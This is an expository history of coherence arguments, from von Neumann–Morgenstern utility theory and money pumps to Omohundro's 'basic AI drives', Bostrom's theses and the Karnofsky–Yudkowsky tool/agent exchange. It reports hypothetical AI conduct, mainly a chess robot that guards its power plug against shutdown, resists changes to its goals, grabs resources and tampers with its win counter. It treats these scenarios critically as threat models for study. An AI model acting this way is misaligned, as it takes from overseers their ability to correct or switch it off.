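# Coherence arguments and MIRI's case that advanced AI will be dangerously goal-directed: a history of the debate

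## Expected utility, money pumps and the outline of the argument

A coherence argument draws a conclusion about the structure of an agent's choices from the claim that choosing otherwise would be self-defeating. According to the argument, if no consistent set of values and probabilities fits what an agent does, the agent will sometimes needlessly lose things it wants. Very capable agents presumably avoid that, so a very capable AI should look, at least from the outside, like an *expected utility maximiser*, an agent that gives every outcome a number and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average.

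Economists, statisticians and philosophers worked out the mathematics between the 1920s and the 1950s, mostly to describe human choices. People at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did the most to turn it into a warning about AI. MIRI is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under a different name. Its staff study the dangers of AI that is smarter than humans, and they are more pessimistic about those dangers than most of the field. They combined the coherence argument with a second claim, that expected utility maximisers resist shutdown and gather power, and concluded that advanced AI is very dangerous by default. Much of the debate that followed is about exactly what the axioms require and what an agent loses by violating them.

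### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

Decision theorists start from one relation, X ≽ Y, which means that an agent finds X at least as good as Y. The agent strictly prefers X (X ≻ Y) if X ≽ Y holds but Y ≽ X does not, and is indifferent (X ∼ Y) if both hold.

The things an agent compares include uncertain ones. A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to one. A raffle ticket is a lottery in this sense, and so is a walk under a doubtful sky. A *utility function* u gives every outcome a number, higher for better. The *expected utility* of a lottery L, which yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, is the weighted average

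EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. With the umbrella, she stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which is worth 5 to her. Without it, she gets wet if it rains, which is worth 0, and stays dry and unencumbered if it doesn't, which is worth 10.

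- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So she should take the umbrella. If the utilities were instead 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free and dry, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The size of the gaps between utilities therefore matters, as well as their order. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves every choice unchanged.

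In 1926 Frank Ramsey had the idea of using lotteries to measure the gaps between options in someone's ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a person who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for sure and a lottery over the other two, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until she is indifferent. If she becomes indifferent when that chance is 3/4, then on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75.

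Utility in this sense measures preference, not pleasure or money. Someone who would rather give her savings away than spend them assigns a higher utility to giving them away.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

This assumes that an agent should judge a lottery by its average. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued for this assumption by starting from preferences alone and placing four conditions on them. Below, pX + (1−p)Z stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, and X, Y and Z may themselves be lotteries.

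1. *Completeness*: for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. Between any two options the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
2. *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. *Independence*: for all X, Y and Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z. Mixing the same third thing into both options, at the same probability, leaves the preference between them alone.
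4. *Continuity*: if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then for some p from 0 to 1 the agent is indifferent between Y and pX + (1−p)Z. Some gamble between the better and the worse thing exactly matches the one in the middle.

The independence axiom needs its "if and only if", which is easy to drop by accident. An agent might prefer a guaranteed million dollars to everything else and be indifferent among all smaller chances of winning it, even between 99% and 1%. If the condition ran only from left to right, this agent would satisfy all four axioms, but no utility function would fit its preferences.

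People have doubted every one of the four. For completeness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how an agent should compare a world in which two more people learn to read with a world in which two more people reach the age of sixty. An economist who takes a preference to be nothing more than a disposition to choose will shrug at this, since the agent has to choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and on that reading an agent may simply not have one. Continuity looks wrong to anyone who would refuse every gamble between death and ten dollars. (The same people cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.)

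Independence has the most famous counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. One ticket is drawn from a hundred. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure $2,400. In the second choice, one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people take the 33 tickets at $2,500. The second choice is the first with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets in both options. By independence those tickets shouldn't matter, so no utility function fits both answers.

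Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M, L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). That function is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

For a finite number of outcomes, the proof goes as follows. By completeness and transitivity, the agent can rank the outcomes from worst to best. The worst gets utility 0 and the best gets 1. By continuity, each outcome in between has a matching gamble, as in the Bangkok example, which the agent likes exactly as much as the outcome itself. The gamble gives the best outcome with some chance q and the worst otherwise, and q is the utility of the outcome it matches. In a lottery whose prizes have chances p₁, p₂, and so on, we can replace each prize with its matching gamble, and by independence the agent likes the new lottery exactly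 as much as the old one. The new lottery is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and its chance of the best is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …, which is the original lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

The mathematician derived the utilities from the agent's preferences alone, without looking inside the agent. An agent could run on habit, a lookup table or the votes of a committee, and the utility function would still exist if its preferences obeyed the axioms. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* says that rational decision makers "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility. Results of this kind are aptly called *representation theorems*, since they justify describing an agent as an expected utility maximiser.

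The people who brought the idea into AI safety knew this. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a hospital administrator who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as he can. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and no options fall in between. An observer can then describe him as pricing a life at $510,000, or equally well at $590,000, even if he has never let himself think of a figure.

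The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent that breaks an axiom will lose money or harm itself in any other way. Establishing that takes a separate argument.

### The money pump

The classic example involves circular preferences. In Yudkowsky's version, set in a pizzeria, an agent prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(onions) > u(pineapple) > u(mushrooms) > u(onions).

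Suppose each preference is strong enough that the agent will pay a cent to act on it. The agent starts with a mushroom slice. It pays a cent to swap mushrooms for pineapple, another to swap pineapple for onions, and a third to swap onions for mushrooms. It now has the slice it began with and is three cents poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the seller can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. (Yudkowsky charges for only one of the three swaps, so his agent loses a cent a round.) The agent approved of every trade, but by its own preferences it would have done better to keep its slice and its money.

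This version of the argument is flawed because it assumes that the agent trades as if each offer were the last, and a less short-sighted agent needn't. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) insists that a proper money pump must work on an agent that knows every offer in advance, because otherwise the loss might show only that the seller knew more. Suppose the agent knows that exactly three swaps are coming and reasons backwards. At the third swap, it would pay to turn onions into mushrooms. Accepting the second swap therefore means ending up with mushrooms, three cents down, and the agent likes pineapple better than that. So it pays a cent for the pineapple slice, which it wanted, and refuses every later swap.

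Gustafsson has a repair, which he calls the Upfront Money Pump. In pizza terms, the agent again holds mushrooms and hears all the offers beforehand:

1. Pay a cent now, keep the mushroom slice, and the trading ends.
2. If it refuses, it may swap mushrooms for onions free of charge, and the trading ends.
3. If it refuses again, it may swap mushrooms for pineapple free of charge.

An agent that turned down all three offers would keep its slice without paying. But it can foresee that at the last offer it would take the pineapple. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between onions and pineapple, and it would take the onions. That makes the first offer in effect a choice between onions and mushrooms minus a cent. The agent prefers mushrooms to onions by more than a cent, so it pays a cent for a slice it already owned, even though it foresaw its later choices and chose carefully at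 each step.

That argument is much better, but it still relies on assumptions. One is that the options an agent has already turned down don't affect what it chooses next. Gustafsson defends this assumption at length, and opponents of the AI argument later challenged it. Another concerns what counts as the same outcome. An agent could protest that mushrooms it has paid for needlessly are a different outcome from mushrooms it kept for free, and that its preferences over this longer list of outcomes contain no cycle. Gustafsson replies that if anyone may split outcomes as finely as they like, every sequence of choices counts as consistent. He allows outcomes to be split only by differences that a rational agent could care about.

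Circular preferences are only one way to violate the axioms. Gustafsson claims compelling money pumps against agents who violate completeness, transitivity or independence. For violations of continuity, he offers what he himself describes as only almost a money pump.

### Dominated strategies and Dutch books

The pizza example uses money only for convenience. The eater's general mistake is following a *dominated strategy*, a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Yudkowsky illustrates this with fruit. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. This is a mistake however she values oranges against apples, because she has as many oranges as before and three fewer apples. She came out behind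 because her trades fit no single exchange rate. She gave four apples for each orange she received, but accepted only two and three apples for the oranges she traded away.

A *Dutch book* is the same kind of trap for beliefs, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own degrees of belief but together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on Dutch book arguments works through the example of someone who is 51% confident that a statement is true and also 51% confident that it is false. She will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the statement is true, and 51 cents for one that returns a dollar if it is false. If she buys both, she pays $1.02 and gets back one dollar whether or not the statement is true.

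The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general result that whenever an agent's betting odds break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no such set exists when the odds obey the rules. The word "coherent" comes from this field, where the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti used it in 1937 for degrees of belief that do not allow a Dutch book.

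Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences, so they cannot show on their own that it maximises expected utility. An agent whose odds leave it open to a loss may also never suffer one, because it can decline to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that the same faulty odds would guarantee the agent a profit if someone took the other side of every bet. The theorem shows that the agent is vulnerable, but how much this matters depends on who is around to exploit it. That question becomes important again when the agent is a machine.

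### The argument in outline

With these pieces in place, the case for danger goes like this:

1. Sufficiently capable agents avoid dominated strategies.
2. Agents that avoid dominated strategies look like expected utility maximisers. So sufficiently capable agents look like expected utility maximisers.
3. Expected utility maximisers pursue their goals in ways that conflict with human control, for instance by resisting shutdown and by gathering resources.
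4. So advanced AI is dangerous by default.

Critics have gone after every link, at different times and for different reasons.

The second step is mathematical, and for years it drew the least criticism. Its defenders cited theorems by von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Cox, along with the complete class theorem. In 2023 critics replied that none of these results shows that an agent risks following a dominated strategy unless it looks like an expected utility maximiser. Of the four, only the complete class theorem deals with dominated strategies, and it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The critics mainly disputed completeness, arguing that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid every dominated strategy without being an expected utility maximiser.

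An earlier group of critics, writing between 2018 and 2020, accepted the second step but denied that it leads to the third. If an "outcome" can include everything the agent did along the way, then any behaviour maximises some utility function. (Gustafsson restricts the splitting of outcomes to block this move.) The fact that an AI looks like a maximiser would then be no evidence about whether it will resist being switched off. The premise that the AI has goals about the state of the world needs separate support.

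The claim that maximisers resist control has its own technical literature. From 2015 on, researchers built mathematical models of agents with an off switch and of agents that can gain or lose options. Others disputed how far the results apply outside the models.

The first step sounds the safest, and whether it holds is largely an empirical question. Between 2021 and 2023, some writers recast it as a claim about pressure, in which losing things gives an agent, or whoever trains it, a reason to remove inconsistencies. How strong that reason is remains open to question. Since 2023, researchers have also tested whether more capable trained models are more consistent.

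The conclusion also needs a premise that the outline leaves unstated. A maximiser whose goals matched what people want would not threaten them, so "dangerous by default" assumes that developers will not arrive at such goals without a special effort. Coherence arguments do not support that assumption, and MIRI's researchers argued for it separately.

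## 2000–2014: Utility maximisers enter the case for AI danger

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original aim, to speed up the creation of AI smarter than people, was nearly the opposite of its present one. Within a few years Yudkowsky had decided that such an AI could easily be a catastrophe, and the institute began working on how to build a safe one. From 2006 it ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, where it presented its concerns to engineers and investors. It sold the conference and its name to Singularity University at the end of 2012, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013.

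### Minds as optimisers

Yudkowsky's best-known formal publication of the period is his chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. In much of the chapter, he warned readers not to picture an AI as a kind of person. He argued that human minds take up a tiny corner of the space of possible minds because evolution built them all to nearly the same plan, and that an AI need not have envy, malice or kindness.

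To avoid guessing at such a mind's feelings, Yudkowsky described it as an *optimisation process*, a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. On this account, people come to harm as a side effect. In the chapter's most famous line, he wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but that you are made of atoms it can use for something else.

In a blog post the same year, he put a number on the idea. Take all the outcomes that were possible and rank them by the system's preferences. Then count how many are at least as good as the one it achieved. The system's optimisation power, in bits, is

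log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

A system has exerted 10 bits of optimisation if only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is as good as the one it achieved. An observer who can't predict any of the chess champion Garry Kasparov's moves can still predict that the game will end in a position where he has won.

This measure needs only a ranking of outcomes. It doesn't involve gambles or the size of the gaps between utilities, so an agent could break the independence axiom daily and still score very highly. A powerful optimiser in this sense is therefore not automatically an expected utility maximiser. (The ranking does have to cover every pair of outcomes, so completeness is already there, unannounced.)

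Yudkowsky thought that people should maximise expected utility. In January 2008 he turned Allais's counterexample to independence into a money pump. The victim prefers a certain $24,000 to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but also prefers a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. He is about to watch the roll of a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, he gets nothing. Otherwise he gets $24,000 if a switch is set to A, or a 33/34 chance of $27,000 if it is set to B.

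The switch starts at A. Before the roll, setting B offers a 33% chance (0.34 × 33/34) of $27,000. The victim prefers this to a 34% chance of $24,000, so he pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the die then shows 34 or less, setting A would guarantee him $24,000, so he pays another cent to move the switch back.

Like the simple version of the pizza example, this money pump works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. It was also a lesson in reasoning for human readers. Steve Omohundro turned such arguments into a forecast about machines.

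### Omohundro's vulnerabilities

Omohundro, a computer scientist, ran a small company called Self-Aware Systems and sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board. He approached the subject as a software engineer. In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he listed disasters caused by bugs, such as the $500 million Ariane 5 rocket that blew up 40 seconds after launch because of a number overflow, and concluded that people shouldn't write software at all. His company was working on systems that would write and revise their own code, and he wanted to know what such a system would become after many revisions.

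Stephen Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) argued that self-improving AIs would all converge on one design, the rational agent of von Neumann and Morgenstern's economics.

The argument starts with an AI that has some goal and can foresee the effects of its actions. Improving its own software would make every later action more effective, so self-improvement would help with almost any goal. Omohundro didn't expect designers to be able to prevent it. He told the Stanford audience that a system without access to its own code could build a proxy with the new design, hire outsiders, or run improved code on top of the old.

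Next he had to show that self-improvement would lead an AI to maximise expected utility. In his *Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) explained why the existing theorems did not help as they stood. Von Neumann and his successors began with axioms that a rational agent was supposed to accept, but an AI that grew out of a neural network or an evolutionary algorithm need not accept them. He thought it would be far more persuasive to show that an AI would be worse off if it broke them.

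He called this kind of loss a *vulnerability*, meaning anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit by the system's own standards. He meant physical resources: space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Computing or building anything takes some of each, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid waste, whatever its designers intended.

Omohundro distinguished three kinds of choice in which a system can be vulnerable:

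- *Known outcomes.* Someone with circular preferences among San Francisco, Palo Alto and Berkeley will drive round and round, burning fuel.
- *Known probabilities*, as at a roulette wheel, where a bookmaker can catch an inconsistent gambler with a Dutch book.
- *Unknown probabilities*, as at a horse race, where people judge the odds differently. A bookmaker can set the same trap here.

In an appendix to the 2007 paper, he claimed to derive the expected utility theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. He told the Summit that a system with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent.

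Omohundro also explained why an AI would remove its vulnerabilities when people still have theirs. He argued that evolution repairs only the weaknesses that circumstances expose. He recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, natural selection would have removed the habit. An AI that can inspect its own design can search for vulnerabilities in situations that have never come up, and it has an incentive to fix each one it finds. *Homo economicus*, the economists' perfectly rational agent, is a poor model of human beings, but Omohundro expected it to fit machines much better.

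Omohundro qualified his argument the following year. In his *AGI-08 Talk*, at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis, he said that a system would remove its irrationalities if doing so did not take too many resources. Repairing a flaw that nobody exploits may use more resources than the flaw wastes. So the argument predicts that systems will move towards maximising expected utility, but how far they move depends on the resources that flaws waste and repairs use, which Omohundro had no way to estimate.

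Omohundro used money pumps and Dutch books, which philosophers and economists had long used to argue about how people ought to choose, to predict how machines will choose. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who became a leading critic of coherence arguments in 2023, concluded that Omohundro's 2007 paper seems to be the original source of the claim that agents are open to exploitation unless they can be represented as expected utility maximisers. He also found that the paper's derivation of this claim overlooks completeness and continuity. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also lists Omohundro's 2007 and 2008 papers and Yudkowsky's later writing among the inspirations for the argument.

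### From rationality to drives

Omohundro's second paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), is much better known. He opens it by asking what harm a chess-playing robot could do. He answers that, without special precautions, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety, even if nobody programmed it to do so. He calls such tendencies *drives*, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

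The drive for self-preservation shows how the reasoning works. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins. It expects to win 10,000 more games if it keeps running and none if someone unplugs it, and there is a 10% chance that someone will. Guarding the plug would take as long as playing five games and cut that chance to 9%.

- Ignore the plug: 0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000 games
- Guard the plug: 0.91 × 9,995 ≈ 9,095 games

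The robot tries to stop people from unplugging it because its goal is to win as many games as possible, and it can't win any without power. It doesn't fear death or value its existence for its own sake.

The chess robot protects its utility function for a similar reason. A future version with different goals would spend its time on something other than chess, and the current version rates that outcome very low. Omohundro's later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), describes someone trying to make the robot value checkers as well. The robot resists because it would then play less chess.

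He allowed for three exceptions. A utility function could refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the system for the time during which its stored utility function is set to zero. Storing the function could take so many resources that the system would benefit from deleting the unused parts. And a system might benefit from giving itself a real desire for revenge and letting its rivals see it, since that would deter them from attacking. He credited this last case to Carl Shulman.

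The robot's record of its wins is another weak point. If its designers tell it to maximise the number in a memory register that counts its wins, it can increase the number directly instead of playing chess. Omohundro compared this to the rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their pleasure centres and refused food. He proposed defining utility in terms of what the designers want to happen in the world, which removes the incentive to tamper with the counter. It also makes the robot's utility depend on the state of the world, and gives it a reason to stay switched on.

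The drive to acquire resources worried him most. At the Summit he said, "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship." More energy, matter and computing power help with nearly any goal, and unless the robot's utility function takes other people into account, it has no reason to care whom it takes these resources from.

The economics is most visible in the drive for efficiency. Suppose two programs share a fixed amount of memory, S. The first takes time T₁(s) to run if it gets s of the memory, and the second takes T₂(S − s) with the rest. To minimise the total, set the derivative with respect to s to zero, which gives

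T₁′(s) = T₂′(S − s)

The best split is the one where a little extra memory would speed up either program equally. Otherwise, the system could gain by moving memory to the program that benefits more. Omohundro applied this harmless rule from ordinary microeconomics to hardware, to the size of hearts and lungs, and to which memories are worth keeping.

His conclusions were less bleak than those MIRI's staff would draw. In the Summit talk he listed creativity among the drives and thought it might lead to music, love and poetry. He hoped that a carefully chosen utility function would restrain the other drives, and he wanted a broad public discussion of which human values to include in it.

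The calculation about the plug uses expected utility, but an agent that prefers more chess to less and looks ahead has the same reason to guard its power supply. It would still have that reason if it had gaps in its preferences about other things or handled some gambles inconsistently. The theorem was meant to make the argument general. If every self-improving system ends up as an expected utility maximiser, then a conclusion about maximisers applies to neural networks and theorem provers alike.

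However, the theorem doesn't determine which outcomes have high utility. A robot that gave its highest utility to shutting down promptly on request would also have no vulnerabilities, and it would let anyone unplug it. Omohundro acknowledged that a careful choice of utility function could counteract the drives. His claim that most systems would have these drives therefore depends on a judgement about which utility functions people are likely to build.

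An early critique questioned the inference that an exploitable AI would become rational. In *AI prediction case study 5* (2013), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted as nearly certain that an AI *could* develop Omohundro's drives, but thought the claim that AIs very probably *would* needed several further assumptions. People are exploitable in theory, and they do make some poor purchases, such as extended warranties, but they seldom lose money repeatedly in the same blatant way. An expected utility maximiser would act to prevent even small avoidable losses, but a system that isn't one yet has no reason to do the same.

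Such a system could also have a reason not to become a maximiser. Maximisers sacrifice whatever their utility function leaves out, so a system with a poor understanding of its own values could permanently lose some of them by writing down the wrong function. A group of agents might also agree to forgo full rationality to get along.

Armstrong and colleagues also offered humans as a counterexample, since people often pass up chances to become more rational and trade mental sharpness for pleasure. This objection is weaker because, as a commenter replied, rationality in Omohundro's argument is a means to other ends, and it is sensible to give up some of a means to get an end. Someone who spends her savings on a trip to Tahiti may still have wanted money. The reply doesn't answer the other objections, though, and the one about small losses seems to me the most serious, since Omohundro himself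 had made the repair depend on what the agent would have to give up for it.

### Bostrom's two theses

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most influential version of the case for danger in a 2012 paper and then in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He based it on two theses.

According to the *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and he sees no reason why more of this skill should bring decent values. To show how widely minds could vary, he compares the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different to us, but they are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply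 that giving a superintelligent system a particular goal would be easy.

Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is a tidier version of Omohundro's drives. According to the thesis, some intermediate goals help with such a wide range of final goals and situations that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests that something pushes the AI the way hunger pushes an animal. Hibbard (2014), an AI researcher, similarly wrote of instrumental actions instead of drives.

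Together, the theses suggest that AI is dangerous, because an AI might have almost any goal and, whatever its goal, will probably seek resources that people are using. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, Yudkowsky agreed with Omohundro that convergence does not rule out a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals are safe for humanity. But he thought convergence makes most AIs extremely dangerous, merely because they are indifferent to one or more things people value.

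Bostrom's two theses depend very little on coherence. The orthogonality thesis doesn't involve it, and instrumental convergence requires only an agent that has a final goal and chooses means to it, which is a much weaker condition than having preferences that satisfy all four axioms. Bostrom could therefore drop the expected utility theorem and keep both theses. The theorem also wouldn't establish instrumental convergence, because a perfectly coherent agent can value things that give it no use for power, such as doing exactly what it was told in the last minute.

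But maximisation does affect how far an AI goes. One example in *Superintelligence* is an AI with the seemingly modest goal of making at least a million paperclips. After making them, it still can't be certain that it counted correctly. If it is 99.9999% sure, and more sensors, more computers and a few spare paperclips would make it 99.99999% sure, the gain in probability is nine in ten million. A maximiser that cares about nothing else will use any amount of matter and energy to get that gain, and then try to increase the probability further. An agent that was content to be almost sure could stop. Bostrom found this only somewhat reassuring, because an agent willing to accept any plan that is good enough may still choose an extreme one.

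By 2014 there were two arguments for the same fear. Omohundro had tried to show that an AI would become a utility maximiser because inconsistent preferences would leave it worse off, while Bostrom assumed an agent with goals and asked what it would do. Many later discussions conflated the two, and people often answered objections to one by defending the other.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky questioned their shared assumption that the dangerous AI would be an agent. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. In May 2012 he published a long post on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had started, explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute. One of his objections was that its staff had neglected the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*.

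Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It considers many routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. If the user dislikes the route, she changes the settings or ignores it. The program doesn't try to make her take the route, and it gains nothing by deceiving her. Karnofsky denied that the program was driven by a quantity it was trying to maximise, though he conceded in passing that one could fit a utility function to what it does, as one could to any set of actions. Critics gave that concession much more weight six years later.

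He thought a far more capable AI could work the same way. Both a tool and an agent would begin by calculating which action would best promote some quantity P, given the available data. The agent would then carry out that action, while the tool would report it, along with the likely consequences and the main alternatives, and leave the decision to people. All the software he knew of worked roughly like a tool, so he saw no reason to treat agents as the default.

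Yudkowsky replied in June. He described Karnofsky's proposal as a planning oracle, a system that answers questions about what to do, and denied that it was an obvious design the institute had missed. He argued that researchers had proposed many ideas for safe AI, and that few of the prominent people who wrote about the future of AI had suggested this one.

The more substantial part of his answer concerned the report. A driver can see roughly what following a route would involve, but nobody could do that with a plan to cure a disease or reorganise an economy drawn up by a mind much smarter than ours. The system would have to choose which of millions of consequences to mention. To choose well, it would need a good model of what its users care about. A search for plans that score highly on P can also turn up plans that are terrible in every respect P leaves out, and having a human approve the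 plan is little protection if the human can't tell that it is terrible. Yudkowsky concluded that even a tool would need experts who had spent years on the problems the institute was studying.

I think both had a point, though they were partly talking about different things. Karnofsky showed that being very good at finding plans doesn't by itself make a system want to carry them out, or give it a reason to avoid being switched off. Yudkowsky showed that a system can produce dangerous plans without wanting to carry them out. His reply hardly depends on coherence, because Karnofsky's tool already includes a maximising step, in which it calculates the best action, and Yudkowsky worried about what that step would find.

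Karnofsky later moved some way towards the institute's view. In the Cold Takes post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, he thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will "aim" at particular states of the world, much as a chess program aims at checkmate. His argument rests on consumer demand rather than money pumps. He expects people to want assistants that find creative ways to reach whatever goal they are given, such as getting a great television at a great price, and developers to build them.

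Meanwhile, the coherence argument was becoming common ground on LessWrong. In December 2012, the post *Why you must maximize expected utility* introduced the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to the site's readers and credited Yudkowsky with showing how violating one of them can turn a person into a money pump. Its conclusion applies to anyone with "a consistent direction in which you are trying to steer the future", which Karnofsky had said Google Maps lacks. Its *Math appendix* drops the continuity axiom but represents preferences as total preorders, rankings in which any two gambles are comparable, so it assumes completeness from the start.

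## 2015–2019: Yudkowsky's argument that capable agents look coherent

Omohundro had put his derivation in the appendix of a technical paper, and LessWrong's readers had seen the theorem mainly as a list of axioms. Yudkowsky wrote a version for people who wanted to know why they should believe it. He wrote it for Arbital, a short-lived website of explanatory articles, as part of a large collection on AI alignment, the problem of building advanced AI that is safe to run.

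The main essay, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, dates from 2017, but Yudkowsky didn't post it on LessWrong until 12 May 2019. By then, one of the best-known objections to the argument, by AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, had been on the site for five months, as the index page *Coherence Arguments* shows. Some of the companion pages on Arbital go back to 2015. Yudkowsky also used three of the examples in his talk *The AI Alignment Problem* at Stanford on 5 May 2016.

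Yudkowsky begins by asking why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics. To answer, he takes agents whose choices fit no utility function and works out what they lose.

### What each inconsistency costs

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* illustrates circular preferences with a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, he takes a $50 taxi ride to each city he prefers and ends up back where he started, having spent $150. Yudkowsky notes that this is a loss only if the traveller also consistently wants money, or something money can buy. Any consistent ranking of the three cities would avoid this, and the argument gives no reason to choose one ranking over another.

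The hospital administrator, whom Yudkowsky calls Robert, loses lives. He comes from a psychology experiment of 2000, in which people read that Robert could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on the hospital's other needs. Most of them got angry with him for even considering the question. In the essay, Robert has $100 million and a long list of options, including these:

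- $10,000 to train nurses in hygiene, saving an expected 100 lives ($100 per life)
- $100,000 for a dialysis machine, saving 3 lives (about $33,000 per life)
- $1,000,000 for the liver, saving 1 life

Suppose he pays for the liver and turns down the other two. No single price per life is consistent with these choices, because he has spent a million dollars to save one life and refused to save a hundred at $100 each. If he cancelled the transplant, he could pay for the training and the machine, save 103 people instead of one, and have $890,000 left.

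Yudkowsky assumes that Robert cares only about how many lives he saves. If no single price per life is consistent with his purchases, he could save more people by spending the same money differently. This holds only for options that are small compared with the budget. An option that saves 100,000 people for $200 million is a bargain at $2,000 per life, but Robert can't afford it. With $4 million left, he may have to save 8 people for $4 million because saving 15 would cost $5 million. The price also needs to be the same only for purchases that draw on the same budget. If the law gave two wards separate budgets, Robert could pay far more per life in one than in the other without wasting anything.

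He might also value some lives more than others, for instance a ten-year-old's at five times a seventy-year-old's. His goal is then no longer to save as many lives as possible, but he can still be wasteful. He might move money so that two more children live and eight more old people die, and elsewhere twice give up one child to save two old people. Overall, the same number of children live and four more old people die. This is the same mistake the fruit trader makes, and Yudkowsky switches to apples and oranges here because they are less distracting.

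None of these examples involves chance. To include it, Yudkowsky wants to show that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must multiply its utilities by numbers of *some* kind, and then work out which rules those numbers obey. This way, he doesn't have to assume that the agent has probabilities. He relies on theorems he doesn't prove for the first step. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses some small trades for the second.

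Suppose an agent gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7. Someone offers it 0.8 apples if a coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. The agent values this offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples and accepts, so it loses 0.2 apples however the coin lands. If the weights add up to less than 1, it misses good trades instead. With weights that add up to 0.9, it values a guaranteed 1.1 apples at 0.99 apples and won't give up one apple for them.

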